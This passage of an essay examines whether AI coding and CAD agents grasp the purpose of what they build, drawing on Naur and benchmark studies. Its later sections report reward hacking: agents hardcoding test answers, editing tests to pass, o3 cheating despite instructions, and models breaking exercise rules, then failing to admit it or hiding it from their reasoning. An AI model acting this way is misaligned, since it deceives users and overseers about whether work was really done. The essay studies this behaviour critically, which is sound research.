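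Each session began with no memory of the previous ones. Carlini told the agents to keep detailed notes on the project's state and update them often. Naur would have expected such notes to be inadequate, but they were at least good enough for the agents to build a working compiler. He seems to have underestimated how much a reader can do with code and notes, at least for familiar kinds of program.

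Still, some of the agents' problems resembled group B's. They often rewrote code that the program already contained, so Carlini gave one agent the job of merging the duplicates. Towards the end, new features often broke old ones, so he added stricter automatic checks. He couldn't get the agents to overcome several of the compiler's limitations. For example, GCC produced more efficient code even with all its optimisations turned off.

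A lack of memory might explain these problems, since an agent that doesn't know a function exists is likely to write it again. But Carlini thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of what the model, Claude Opus 4.6, could do. A model that wasn't good enough at designing compilers might have had the same problems even if it remembered everything. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to give the same model the same job with and without memory of its earlier sessions.

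Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler tools LLVM and Clang, reviewed the code. According to Willison, Lattner was generally impressed and concluded that agents are automating implementation, which makes design and stewardship more important. Stewardship is close to what Naur thought kept a program alive.

### What maintainers would accept

Naur's story also suggests testing agents by asking a program's maintainers whether they would accept the agents' changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has published two relevant studies.

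METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an agent on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of the tasks, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points. When METR staff reviewed some of its work by hand, none of it was ready to add to the project as it stood. They found problems with test coverage, formatting and general code quality.

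In the later study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without being told whether a person or a machine had written them. The changes came from five models and addressed 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted.

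The maintainers would have merged only 68% of those human changes, which shows how much such judgements can vary. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a 34% rate would become 50%. Even after this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the automatic tests. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that pass the tests.

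In some cases, the maintainers said that the change did not solve the problem or broke other code. In others, they objected to its quality, for example because it was too long or ignored the project's conventions. A quality objection could come from the same sort of knowledge that let group A reject group B's patches, but it could also come from a formatting rule that anyone could look up. The study therefore doesn't measure how often the agents lacked a theory of the program.

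METR does not claim that the agents were incapable of better work. Each agent had only one attempt, whereas human programmers normally revise a change after a maintainer comments on it. Better instructions might also have removed many of the problems. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The tasks were small, and the human solutions changed an average of about 17 lines, compared with more than 500 in the earlier study.

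Maintainers from 36 projects set the standards for merging code in a newer benchmark by the software company Cognition. *FrontierCode* (2026), a blog post by another software company, Hyrax, reports that the best model in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8, met those standards on 13.4% of the hardest tasks. That figure isn't comparable with METR's, because Cognition selected those tasks for their difficulty, but it suggests that newer models had not closed the gap on hard work.

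### When nobody has the theory

If an agent loses its theory at the end of a session, the person who used it may still have one. In the *(Im)Paired Programming* experiment, where agents lowered users' understanding of their own code, 54 computer science students built a game like noughts and crosses, with a five-by-five board and two moves per turn. Half worked with an agent that edited their code. The others used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, general examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves.

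Afterwards, each student answered 12 questions about their own program without looking at its code, except for any shown in the questions. Six tested recall, such as which functions the program contained. The other six asked what a piece of code was for, or how the website would behave if someone changed the code in a certain way. The questions about purpose and change come fairly close to testing two of Naur's three abilities.

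The students who had used the agent scored much lower overall, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. They did worse on every kind of question except those about the effects of a change. This exception suggests that they could still work out what code would do when they saw it, though they were less likely to know what it was for.

The students then had to add features to their games, and this time everyone used the chatbot. Those who had used the agent earlier did slightly better, but they also started with better programs. When the researchers adjusted for the quality of the first program, the agent's users did worse, so they were less able to extend code of the same quality.

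Students who accepted the agent's changes one file at a time answered 78% of the questions correctly on average, while those who let changes through without reviewing them answered 62%. But the groups had only seven and six students, and the first group had also done better on a skills test before the experiment. Even that group scored below the average for students who had used the chatbot. The experiment used one short project and an older model, GPT-4.1, so it can't show how well a professional would know a program after working on it with an agent for a year.

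Goedecke describes a way of working that should protect a programmer's theory. He compares everything his agents produce with his own idea of the system, and only about 10% of their output ends up in his finished work. He admits he knows less about the details than if he wrote every line, but says programmers have always relied on some code they don't know in detail.

Carlini chose some parts of his compiler's design and built the tests, but the agents wrote the code without his help and then lost their memory of writing it. He says programmers deploying software they have never personally verified is a real concern. By Naur's definition, a program built this way might be dead as soon as the agents finish it, although a new agent could read the code and form a theory good enough for the next change.

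The same thing could happen on a small scale at the library. Suppose the librarian asks an agent for a complete lending system, checks that the fees are right, and closes the session. She still knows that the library closes three days a week, and the code still contains a 3, but nobody remembers that the closures are the reason for the 3. The agent could have explained this in a comment, which would probably be enough for a single line. Naur doubted that any amount of documentation would be enough for a program of 200,000 lines.

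## Engineering drawings and the reasons behind them

Mechanical engineers also have to change things other people designed. Most use computer-aided design (CAD) software, in which a part usually begins as a flat sketch of lines, arcs and circles. The engineer adds dimensions, such as a width of 100 mm, and constraints, such as a rule that two lines stay parallel, and then gives the sketch a depth to make it solid. The file stores all of this. When someone changes a dimension, a program called a constraint solver calculates where everything else in the sketch has to go.

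Engineers use "design intent" mainly to mean what should happen when a design is changed. *Aligning Constraint Generation with Design Intent in Parametric CAD* (Casey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) quotes one definition as "a CAD model's anticipated behavior when altered", and another that refers to relationships that carry a change in one object over to others. Both definitions describe how a model should change, but an engineer often also needs to know why.

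### A plate with a hole in it

Suppose a plate is 100 mm wide and has a hole centred 50 mm from its left edge. The file could store the hole's position in at least three ways, which give different results if someone widens the plate to 140 mm:

| Stored position | Hole in the first plate | Hole in the wider plate |
|---|---|---|
| `width / 2` | 50 mm | 70 mm |
| `50` | 50 mm | 50 mm |
| `width - 50` | 50 mm | 90 mm |

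Only the first file keeps the hole in the middle. But all three files draw the same initial plate, so a picture of that plate can't show which file the designer made.

The picture also can't show whether centring mattered. The designer may have wanted the plate to hang level from a hook, or the hole may have to meet a bolt that happens to be 50 mm from the left edge. The file doesn't settle this either. A designer who needed the hole at 50 mm for the bolt might have typed `width / 2` because it gave the right number at the time, and the file would then contain a relation that nobody intended.

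*From XR Sketches to CAD* (2026), a paper on turning sketches made in virtual or augmented reality into CAD models, also notes that identical shapes can respond differently to edits. It recommends that an AI system distinguish errors from choices the designer wants to keep, and says the system may need to ask the designer when the sketch gives too little evidence.

Casey and colleagues trained a model to add constraints to existing sketches. They used Autodesk's constraint solver to reward the model for sketches that were "fully constrained", meaning that nothing could move freely, and to penalise it for distorting the shape. The share of fully constrained sketches rose from 8.9% to 93%.

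This should make edits to sketches more predictable, but each of the three stored positions fixes the hole completely, so the solver's feedback would not rank one above another. To simplify the task, the researchers also left out symmetry constraints, which are a natural way to keep a hole in the middle. They call full constraint a prerequisite for preserving design intent, and acknowledge that the solver's feedback was only a proxy for that intent.

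### Twenty questions about unstated intentions

Heesch, Eilermann and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Real-World Engineering Tasks*, tested more directly whether models can work out the reasons behind a design. They wrote 20 questions about product designs that included information such as what the parts do or the order of the steps in a process, but didn't state the goals. Depending on the question, a model had to work out what a system was for, judge whether it suited a given product, weigh costs against benefits, explain a design choice, or recognise an absurd suggestion.

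They tested OpenAI's GPT-4o and three models that they ran on their own computers. Each model answered every question several times, and only its worst answer counted. A wrong answer scored 0, an answer at the level of a junior engineer scored 0.5, and one at the level of a senior engineer scored 1. These are the average scores:

| Task | Qwen2.5 | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Llama 3.3 | GPT-4o | Mean |
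|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infer the product's purpose | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Judge fitness for a use | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.66 |
| Weigh trade-offs | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Explain design choices | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.63 |
| Recognise absurdities | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

The models often gave a correct or plausible use for an unlabelled system. Their explanations of design choices usually followed the surface logic but missed deeper reasons, such as keeping a system modular. Their answers about trade-offs tended to be generic and to leave out diminishing returns.

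Absurd designs were the hardest on average. Some had obvious faults, such as a far too powerful motor. Others would have worked but made no sense in context, and most of the models failed to object to these. Heesch and colleagues suggest that the models had not learned the norms engineers use to tell an appropriate design from one that only functions.

They also noticed that models seldom gave a plain "no" and often expanded the use case instead. Asked about an oversized motor, a model might suggest a heavier load that would justify it. So part of the problem may have been a tendency to avoid disagreement. One could test this by asking the model to choose between the oversized motor and an ordinary one. A model that could recognize the mistake but tended not to object should choose the ordinary one.

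These results can't support very precise conclusions. Every score is consistent with only four questions per category, and if so, one better answer could raise a score by 0.25. Counting only the worst answer also lowers the score of a model that is usually right. The study reports no scores from human engineers on the same test, and all four models are now old.

### Matching a shape and surviving a change

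Newer studies test how well models make and edit CAD parts. Many score the result by how much it overlaps with a reference shape. The score is the volume the two shapes share divided by the total volume they cover together, so a perfect match scores 1.

The mistake in the plate example may barely lower this score. Suppose the wider plate is 100 mm tall and its hole is 10 mm across and should be at 70 mm. A plate with its hole at 50 mm would still score about 0.99, even though the bolt wouldn't go in.

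In *A Design-Intent-Preserving Agent Harness for Parametric CAD Modeling*, Cheng, Zhai and colleagues (2026) measured a CAD model's initial shape separately from its behaviour after a change. Their system uses GPT-5.6 Sol to build an editable CAD model from a picture. They tested it on 100 parts, then increased every extrusion depth (the distance a sketch is extended into a solid) by 10%.

Removing the constraints that tie a new sketch to the existing part hardly changed the overlap for the first shape, which fell from 0.473 to 0.470. The harm showed mainly after the depth change, when only 89% of the models rebuilt without errors, compared with 100% for the full system.

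Still, the test covers only one kind of change. Making the plate 10% thicker would leave the hole where it was in all three files. The system also chooses constraints by checking which points and lines are nearly aligned, equal or symmetrical. It can detect that a hole lines up with something, but not whether the designer intended it to.

*CRAFT* (2026) comes closer to the plate example by counting how often a CAD program stores a secondary value as a formula instead of a fixed number. Its own system used formulas in 66.8% of cases, GPT-5.2 in 47.7%, and GPT-4o in 3.0%. Formulas generally make a part easier to resize, but a program would score higher on this measure for `width / 2` than for `50` even if the bolt required the hole to stay at 50 mm.

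*MIRAGE-CAD* (2026) observes that few evaluations test whether a program's named dimensions actually control its shape. One that does is described by Singh, Dubey and Amador Herrera (2026), in *CADEngBench*. They asked eight models to write programs for 300 parts and, separately, to edit working CAD models. These are the percentages of successes for three of the models:

| Model | Produces a valid solid | Also meets the requirements | Survives changes to a dimension | Edits existing CAD correctly |
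|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.0 | 28.3 | 41.4 | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.7 | 30.0 | 39.8 | 72.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.3 | 22.0 | 31.6 | 70.3 |

For the third score, the researchers set one named dimension to several values and checked each time that the right feature changed by the right amount and that certain other features stayed the same. This score can be higher than the second because it covers only one dimension, while the second covers all the stated requirements. A test like this could distinguish the three plate files if someone had specified what the hole should do.

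The models did better at editing because they started with a part that worked. On parts taken from Autodesk's Fusion software, 247 of 248 edits succeeded when the part had been built by adding a single independent body, but only between 40% and 46% succeeded when its history involved joins, cuts or several bodies. Each model had only one attempt at each edit, so an agent that could check its work might do better.

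### Instructions that leave something out

An edit can also go wrong because the instruction doesn't specify what should happen to the rest of the design. For example, "Widen the plate to 140 mm" leaves open what should happen to the hole.

In *ReliCAD*, Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026) present a system that they say preserves design intent. On 300 edits, it produced a valid part 99.7% of the time, with an average overlap of 0.91. The researchers created some of those edits by changing a dimension in an existing part, letting a constraint solver adjust the related features, and then having the system restore the original. A match with the original is therefore some evidence that the system adjusted the related features too. But the published scores cover only validity and shape, not whether the edited part would survive another change.

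On a second set of edits, the average overlap was only 0.63. Zheng and colleagues attribute this largely to vague instructions that allowed several good results, although the test accepted just one. If so, some of the low-scoring edits may have been reasonable readings of the request.

*LLM4CAD-Editor* (Sun and Sha, 2026) compared three ways of asking for an edit. The model's average overlap with the target was 0.935 when the instruction gave explicit values, 0.871 when it named a CAD operation, and 0.708 when it described a function, such as making a part stronger. There are many ways to make a part stronger, and a good one may not match the target, so the lower score isn't clear evidence that the model handled purposes worse than numbers. An evaluation assisted by a language model found that 82% of the edits satisfied the functional instructions.

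The purposes in that study didn't come from the designers, either. The researchers changed dimensions at random or deleted operations, then had a vision-language model write instructions describing the differences. So the test measures whether a model can turn a stated purpose into a plausible edit, but not whether it can work out why a designer wanted the edit.

*neuralCAD-Edit* (Perrett, Bouchard and McCarthy, 2026) tested AI models on 192 real editing requests from ten professional designers. Some designers typed their requests, and others talked, pointed and drew while handling the CAD model on screen. Expert raters accepted 78% of the edits made by a second human designer, but only 25% of those by GPT-5.2, 10% by Gemini 3 Pro and 5% by Claude Sonnet 4.5. In one example, GPT and Gemini copied a drone's rotors the correct number of times but put them in the wrong places and treated the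 job as finished.

This is good evidence that the models fell well short of professionals at carrying out edits. But the raters judged pictures of the finished part from seven angles, so they couldn't tell whether the part would update correctly the next time someone changed the design. A plate with its hole at 70 mm would look right whether the file contained `width / 2` or `70`.

The models may also get less from pictures than people do. In *BenchCAD* (2026), four OpenAI models edited CAD code from written instructions. Adding pictures of the original part changed three models' overall scores by at most two percentage points. The models did worst when they had pictures of the target but no written instruction.

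### What would test a plate?

A programmer can run the fee line and see what it charges, and the agents that translated Bun had more than 60,000 tests. Designs often have no similar check. The CAD software can confirm that the plate is a valid solid with a hole at 70 mm, but whether the plate is good depends on its loads, how a workshop will make it, and what people will use it for.

Singh and colleagues simulated loads on 164 of their generated parts and compared the stresses and deformations with those in reference designs. One program had wrongly tied other features of a flanged part to the flange's radius. A check at a single size could have missed the mistake. Every version of the part was a valid solid that the simulator could analyse, but at the smallest radius the stress was 3.43 megapascals instead of 1.15.

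The simulation software failed in only 5 of 1,809 attempts. In 554 others, the simulation finished, but the generated part broke an engineering limit or didn't match the reference. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 46.3% of the comparisons that could go ahead.

A simulation requires the location and size of the forces on a part, but the original CAD files didn't include verified operating conditions. Singh and colleagues therefore assigned the loads and supports themselves, and they don't claim that the real parts faced them. The comparison is fair because both designs carry the same load, but it can't show that either part would do its original job. Similarly, someone could write tests for the fee line without asking the library what it wanted to charge.

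Some manufacturing problems are visible in a part's shape. Singh and colleagues required a hole to be no more than eight times as deep as it is wide, so a 2 mm hole through a 20 mm plate would fail. They describe such rules as general checks, not as certification that the part can be made.

An understanding of what a part is for is harder to test. Suppose someone asks for a steel plate 60 mm thick to hold a towel hook. The plate could be a valid solid, keep its hole centred when its width changes, and easily carry the load. An engineer would still object that towels are light and the plate would be far heavier and more expensive than it needs to be. Most of the models that Heesch and colleagues tested failed to make this kind of objection.

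These CAD benchmarks mostly test modification, one of the three abilities Naur thought a programmer needs. They provide much less evidence of the other two, which are whether a model can relate a part to the world and whether it can justify the part's features.

### Does this strengthen the grounding objection?

Bender and Koller object that form alone can't teach meaning. For code, running the program partly answers this objection, because the result is also text. But a metal plate bends under a load or fits over a bolt in the physical world, not in a file, so the objection seems stronger for engineering drawings than it was for the fee line. A simulation can turn some of this behaviour into numbers, but somebody has to choose the loads and check that the simulation resembles the real part.

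One reply is that engineers also learn much of their work from documents. They look up the strength of steel in tables, take safety rules from standards, and learn what a client wants from a written brief. Few have seen a bridge fail, but they can still design safe bridges.

Architecture is similar. Horvath (2026), in *Words, Spaces and Generative AI*, quotes the language researcher Peter Medway: "architects don't build. All they do is configure signs". Horvath also discusses Thomas Markus and Deborah Cameron, who argue that briefs, regulations and other texts help to shape buildings. If knowledge learned from text didn't count, much of what professionals know wouldn't count either.

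But people bring experience to what they read. An engineer who reads that a screw should be finger-tight has probably tightened one. Horvath recounts George Lakoff and Mark Johnson's view that people understand abstract ideas through concrete experience. So the reply shows that someone who already knows the physical world can learn a lot from documents, but it's less clear how much a system can learn from documents alone.

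The absurdity scores only weakly support the idea that missing physical experience was the problem. The DeepSeek model, which DeepSeek made by training a version of Llama further on text, scored 0.63, while Llama 3.3 scored 0.25. Neither model had any physical experience with motors. With so few questions, the difference could be due to chance, but if it is real, further training on text was enough to produce it.

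General knowledge of engineering doesn't explain why this particular hole is at 50 mm. Heesch and colleagues note that designers often leave their intentions undocumented, especially early in a project. If nobody wrote down the reason, an experienced engineer may have to ask the designer or measure the machine. A model can also generate questions for the designer, but it would need a camera, a robot or a person's help to measure the machine.

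## Passing the tests without doing the job

An engineer who can't ask the designer may at least have some measurements that the part must match. Programmers often work from tests in the same way. Suppose the librarian asks an agent for her late-fee program and supplies three tests: a book two days late should cost nothing, one five days late 0.40, and one ten days late 1.40. The usual fee line passes all three, but so does this one:

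`fee = {2: 0, 5: 0.40, 10: 1.40}.get(days, 0)`

It looks up `days` in a list of three stored answers and charges nothing if the number isn't there, so a book six days late is free instead of costing the correct 0.60.

We can't tell from the program why its author stored those three answers. He may have thought the librarian wanted only those, or he may have known she wanted the right fee for every book and stored the three because nobody would check any others. Explaining the request again would help only if he had misunderstood it.

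Researchers call it reward hacking when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the work. The name comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of training that strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score.

### A compiler made of stored answers

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, describe a real program much like the one with three answers. They asked agents to build 30 pieces of software, including a database and a C compiler. The agents could see tests of single features, but not the tests that combined those features. One agent was asked for a compiler and instead produced a 2,900-line table of stored results for the visible test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones.

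The agent wasn't solely responsible. It had earlier written a real compiler, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. A separate search program, which had no information about what a compiler is for, then chose among the agent's attempts by their visible scores, and so picked the table.

Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, each feature worked alone but failed in combination with others. Suppose the library halves its fees for children and never charges anyone more than 5.00. Before the limit is applied, the fee for a child's book 60 days late is half of 57 × 0.20 = 11.40, or 5.70. A program that applies the limit only to adults can pass separate tests of the children's rate and the limit but still charge 5.70.

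Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between visible and hidden scores as reward hacking, though they say failures of this kind weren't deliberate. The gap is a good measure of how far the visible tests overstate a program's quality, but weak evidence of why they do. When the researchers let agents see tests that combined features, the gap for the database fell from 35 points to 9, while the gap for the compiler grew by 25 points. Some of the combinations may simply have been too hard.

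### Tests that contradict the request

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing programming tasks so that nobody could pass them honestly. In one version, a test contradicts the written instructions. The library's request might allow three free days, for example, while a test requires a fee of 0.60 for a book five days late. In another version, two tests contradict each other, so the fee for the same book has to be both 0.40 and 0.60. In the main prompt, the researchers told agents to follow the written request, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if they found a faulty one.

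OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, when the tests contained one wrong expected value, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. It passed only 2.9% of short, self-contained problems whose tests contained one wrong value. Some agents passed by changing the tests, and others by writing code that treated the tested cases specially.

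One wrong value in a test could mislead an honest agent, since tests often contain details that a request leaves out. Passing contradictory tests is harder to excuse, because no ordinary program can charge two different fees for the same book.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the models cheated. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% with a loose prompt to 1% with the strict one. One loose prompt asked for a program that met the specification and passed all the tests, so cheating satisfied the second requirement. But GPT-5 and an older OpenAI model, o3, cheated more than 85% of the time even when the prompt asked only for a program that met the specification. The models did about equally well on the original problems whichever prompt they were given. GPT-5 could evidently recognise a contradiction, and the strict prompt mostly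 changed how it responded.

Letting agents stop and call for a human also helped. On the longer tasks with contradictory tests, this cut GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it made much less difference to Claude Opus 4.1.

### What the models said afterwards

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that the model o3 exploited the scoring in 0.7% of its runs on one collection of tasks. On one task from another collection, where o3 could see the entire scoring program, it eventually did so in every run.

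After o3 produced one such plan, the researchers asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. METR concludes that models like o3 can understand what users want but seem misaligned with their goals. On some other tasks, however, o3 reliably said that its shortcuts were what the user intended.

METR also added instructions to one task, such as telling o3 not to cheat, but they made almost no difference, and o3 still planned a shortcut in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked better because it gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and report the fault. But the tasks were also different, and o3 still cheated on 33% of the short problems under that prompt.

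The ten "no" answers are good evidence that o3 could recognise the plan as contrary to the user's wishes. It defended the shortcuts it used elsewhere, so it wasn't saying "no" to every question about one. But o3 gave these answers after making the plan, in response to a question that drew attention to the user's intention, so they don't establish that it considered that intention while planning. Researchers could look for this by probing and editing the model's internal activity, as in the robot and Othello studies.

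Other models have been less forthcoming. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models hacking exercises with rules about what they could attack. According to AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, every model in the analysis tried to break the rules at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, the models didn't consistently admit it, and they described their actions as wrong less than half the time. AISI acknowledges that some may have misunderstood the rules. Hacking exercises may also encourage rule-breaking more than ordinary programming does.

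Many models write out reasoning before they act, but this isn't a reliable record either. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* cites AISI figures showing that the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave no sign of the forbidden action in 40% of cases, and that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87%. In other cases, a model considered whether a step would count as cheating and then took it.

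A model's own statement is weak evidence because it has other possible causes. The model may only be repeating what people have written about cheating, and the same problem applies to ChatGPT's answers about whether it understood English. Developers also train models to give answers that people approve of. If a model would probably say "no" whether or not the user's intention played any part in its plan, the likelihood ratio is close to 1. It is better evidence when a model states a rule in its reasoning just before breaking it, because the model had at least produced the rule before it acted.

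### Eleven hours or 270

Shortcuts also make it hard to measure what a model can do. METR estimates a model's "50% time horizon", which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. The estimate depended on how METR scored those attempts:

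| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The model did the same things in every row, and only the standard of success changed. A stolen answer is a failure by the standard of the people who set the tasks, but it counts as a success if only the score matters.

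Still, the highest figure doesn't show that the model can do 270 hours of work, because finding the answer to a long task needn't take longer than finding the answer to a short one. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a study of very long programming tasks, found that attempted shortcuts used 5% to 45% as much text as honest attempts at the same task. Agents tried shortcuts on 15 of the 20 audited tasks, though none of these attempts earned credit.

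### Knowing a goal and serving it

An agent could stand in at least four relations to the librarian's goal of charging every borrower correctly:

| Relation to the goal | Behaviour that would be evidence of it |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't represent it | Even when asked directly, the agent can't work out from her request that six days should cost 0.60 |
| The agent represents it | Before writing any code, the agent points out that three stored answers would be wrong for other books |
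| The goal moves the agent | The agent changes the program when her policy changes, even if the tests stay the same |
| The goal is the agent's own | There is no agreed test |

The librarian could check whether the goal affects what the agent writes by adding a maximum fee of 1.40. All three tests would stay the same, because the fee doesn't reach 1.40 until the tenth day. An agent that worked only from the tests would therefore have no reason to write a different program, but one that followed her request would, because a book 20 days late should now cost 1.40 instead of 3.40.

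A goal can also influence an agent's behavior without always determining it. The agent might follow the librarian's request for most of the program but abandon it when a test fails. *ImpossibleBench* shows which one an agent follows when the request and the tests conflict. GPT-5's fall from 92% to 1% suggests that the written request could guide its behavior once the prompt made clear that the request mattered more than the tests.

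A programmer who cares only about his salary can maintain the library's software for years and get every fee right, so good work doesn't show that a goal is the agent's own. Continuing to pursue the goal without being asked doesn't show it either, because a script that someone forgot to switch off will go on calculating fees after the library has abolished them.

### What the user means and how she says it

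*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) proposes a way to measure how much a model responds to what people want rather than how they phrase it. The model should give the same range of answers to two requests with the same intent, and a different range when the intents differ.

Suppose we ask a model to guess a library's fee in cents for books five and ten days late. We ask each question in two wordings, and put each wording to the model twice:

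| Days late | Answers to a formal wording | Answers to a casual wording |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10, 30 | 50, 70 |
| 10 | 110, 130 | 150, 170 |

The method divides the variance of the answers, which is their average squared distance from the overall mean of 90, into three parts:

1. The averages for five and ten days are 40 and 140, each 50 away from 90. The intent therefore accounts for 50² = 2,500.
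2. For either number of days, each wording's average is 20 away from the average for that number. The wording accounts for 20² = 400.
3. Each answer is 10 away from the average for its own wording, which leaves a remainder of 10² = 100.

The total is 3,000, so 83.3% of the variation comes from the intent, 13.3% from the wording, and 3.3% from neither. Kunievsky and Evans also calculate the intent's share of the variation explained by the request (intent and wording together), which here is 2,500 / 2,900, or 0.86. Their overall index is the harmonic mean of the two shares, 0.83 and 0.86, which is 0.85. A model scores well on it only if intent matters more than both wording and chance.

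They wrote 24 estimation questions on subjects such as travel and personal finance, changed the values in each to create 12 intents, and reworded the questions by translating them through several languages and back. Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models and about 50% in the three larger ones. The larger models also reacted more to wording. All five were open-weight models from the Llama and Gemma families, so the results don't cover the agents discussed here.

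The measure tests consistency, not correctness. A model that always charged 20 cents from the first day would answer 100 and 200 however we phrased the question, and would get a perfect score even though every fee was wrong. Kunievsky and Evans acknowledge this and recommend using the measure alongside tests of accuracy. "Intent" also has a fairly narrow meaning here, because the prompt states the number of days and the model doesn't have to work out why someone is asking.

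A low score can't show whether an agent missed a goal or ignored it either, since in both cases its answers stay the same when the intent changes. But a version for code could help show whether a goal affects what an agent does. A researcher could ask for the fee program in ten wordings, with and without the maximum fee, and keep the three tests the same. If the goal does affect the agent's work, the fee for a book 20 days late should depend on the policy and not on the wording.

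### Do agents ask?

The librarian may forget to mention the maximum fee. A good programmer would notice the gap and ask her, but *Ambig-SWE* (2025) found that models struggled to distinguish incomplete requests from complete ones. Interacting with a user about incomplete requests improved the models' performance by up to 74%.

*Asking What Matters* (2026) sets two conditions for a question to be worth asking. The answer should help with the task, and the user should be able to give it. "Should the function return a floating-point number?" could matter to the program, but the librarian may not know what it means. "Is there a maximum that anyone should pay?" meets both conditions.

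*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested this on 100 tasks based on real freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent first questioned a simulated client, and the researchers then started two separate runs from that conversation. In one run the agent built the software, and in the other it answered questions about what the client wanted. The runs were kept separate so that those questions couldn't give the agent hints while it programmed.

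OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna completed 6% of the tasks without talking to the client, 49% after asking its own questions, and 75% when it received the full requirements at the start. GPT-6 Astra did best of the nine models, completing 67% after asking questions. But the instructions told every agent to clarify important details, so the study measures how well agents ask questions when told to, not whether they would ask unprompted. Astra also helped the researchers prepare the tasks, which might have given it an advantage.

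The two runs also show how often a model explains a requirement correctly but fails to meet it. When a model's explanation was correct, its code passed between 86% and 91% of the time. The explanation was right but the code failed for 6.1% to 7.8% of all requirements, depending on the model. In those cases, the agent represented what the client wanted but didn't deliver it. It may not have ignored her, because some requirements are hard to program even for someone who understands them.

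Asking the user helps only if the user knows the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop owner whose checkout keeps timing out and who asks an agent to make it retry the payment. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation was lost. An agent that does exactly what the owner asked will charge customers twice. The owner hasn't thought of this, but the agent could discover it from the records.

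The researchers built 64 tasks of this kind, each with five requirements that an agent could discover in the project. GPT-5.6 Sol met all five on its first attempt in 64.1% of the tasks when given full instructions, but in 10.9% when given only the user's partial instructions. The scores of the eight strongest models fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. The drop is smaller when each requirement is counted separately, with the share that GPT-5.6 Sol met falling from 88.8% to 48.8%.

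Liu and colleagues also examined 100 failed attempts across all twelve models they tested. In 21, the agent ran the program and got output showing the problem, but never fixed it. In 11, it fixed the case the user had complained about and left the underlying rule broken. In the library example, this would be like adding a fourth stored answer after someone complains about the fee for six days.

These failures are hard to classify as either missing the goal or ignoring it. The agents had the evidence, and when the instructions stated the requirements in full, the stronger models usually met them. The prompt mattered here too. Telling the eight strongest models to treat the user's instructions as evidence rather than as a complete specification raised the share of requirements they met on their first attempt by 16 to 34 percentage points.

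### Dennett, Searle and the goal nobody wanted

So far, "goal" has meant something that explains what an agent does. Dennett thought a goal needs to be nothing more than that. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. We can use physics, as we do for a falling stone. We can rely on what the thing was designed for, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring. Or we can take what he called the intentional stance, which means treating the thing as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want, and predicting that it will act accordingly. It is much easier to predict a chess computer by assuming that it wants to win than by following its circuits.

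On Dennett's view, a system really has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour reliably and in detail. We should therefore credit the agent with whichever goal best predicts its behaviour. That goal is to pass the tests if the agent stores three answers when it can see three tests and four when it can see four, and to charge the right fees if it writes the fee line even when nobody will check it.

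This works less well for o3, which rarely cheated on one collection of tasks but always cheated on one task from another. We could say that it wants to do what users ask unless it can see an easy way to a high score, but each exception we add makes the goal less useful for predicting what it will do next, until we are only listing its behaviour.

Searle would object that a description can be useful without being true. Saying that water is trying to reach the sea predicts fairly well where it will go, but nobody thinks that water wants anything. In his view, the agent's goal is only derived from the librarian's.

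Shortcuts are a problem for this answer, because the librarian didn't want three stored answers, and presumably the agent's developers didn't either. METR suggests that this behavior comes from training, where cheating can also earn a high score. If so, people chose the scoring, but the agent ended up pursuing a goal that none of them intended, and it is hard to see whose goal it could be derived from.

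Searle could reply that the agent has no goal of cheating, and that we talk as if it did only for convenience. Dennett would compare training to natural selection, which has no goals but still produced creatures that do. He would ask why training couldn't also give an agent real goals. Searle would answer that evolution gave us brains, while training gave the agent only a program.
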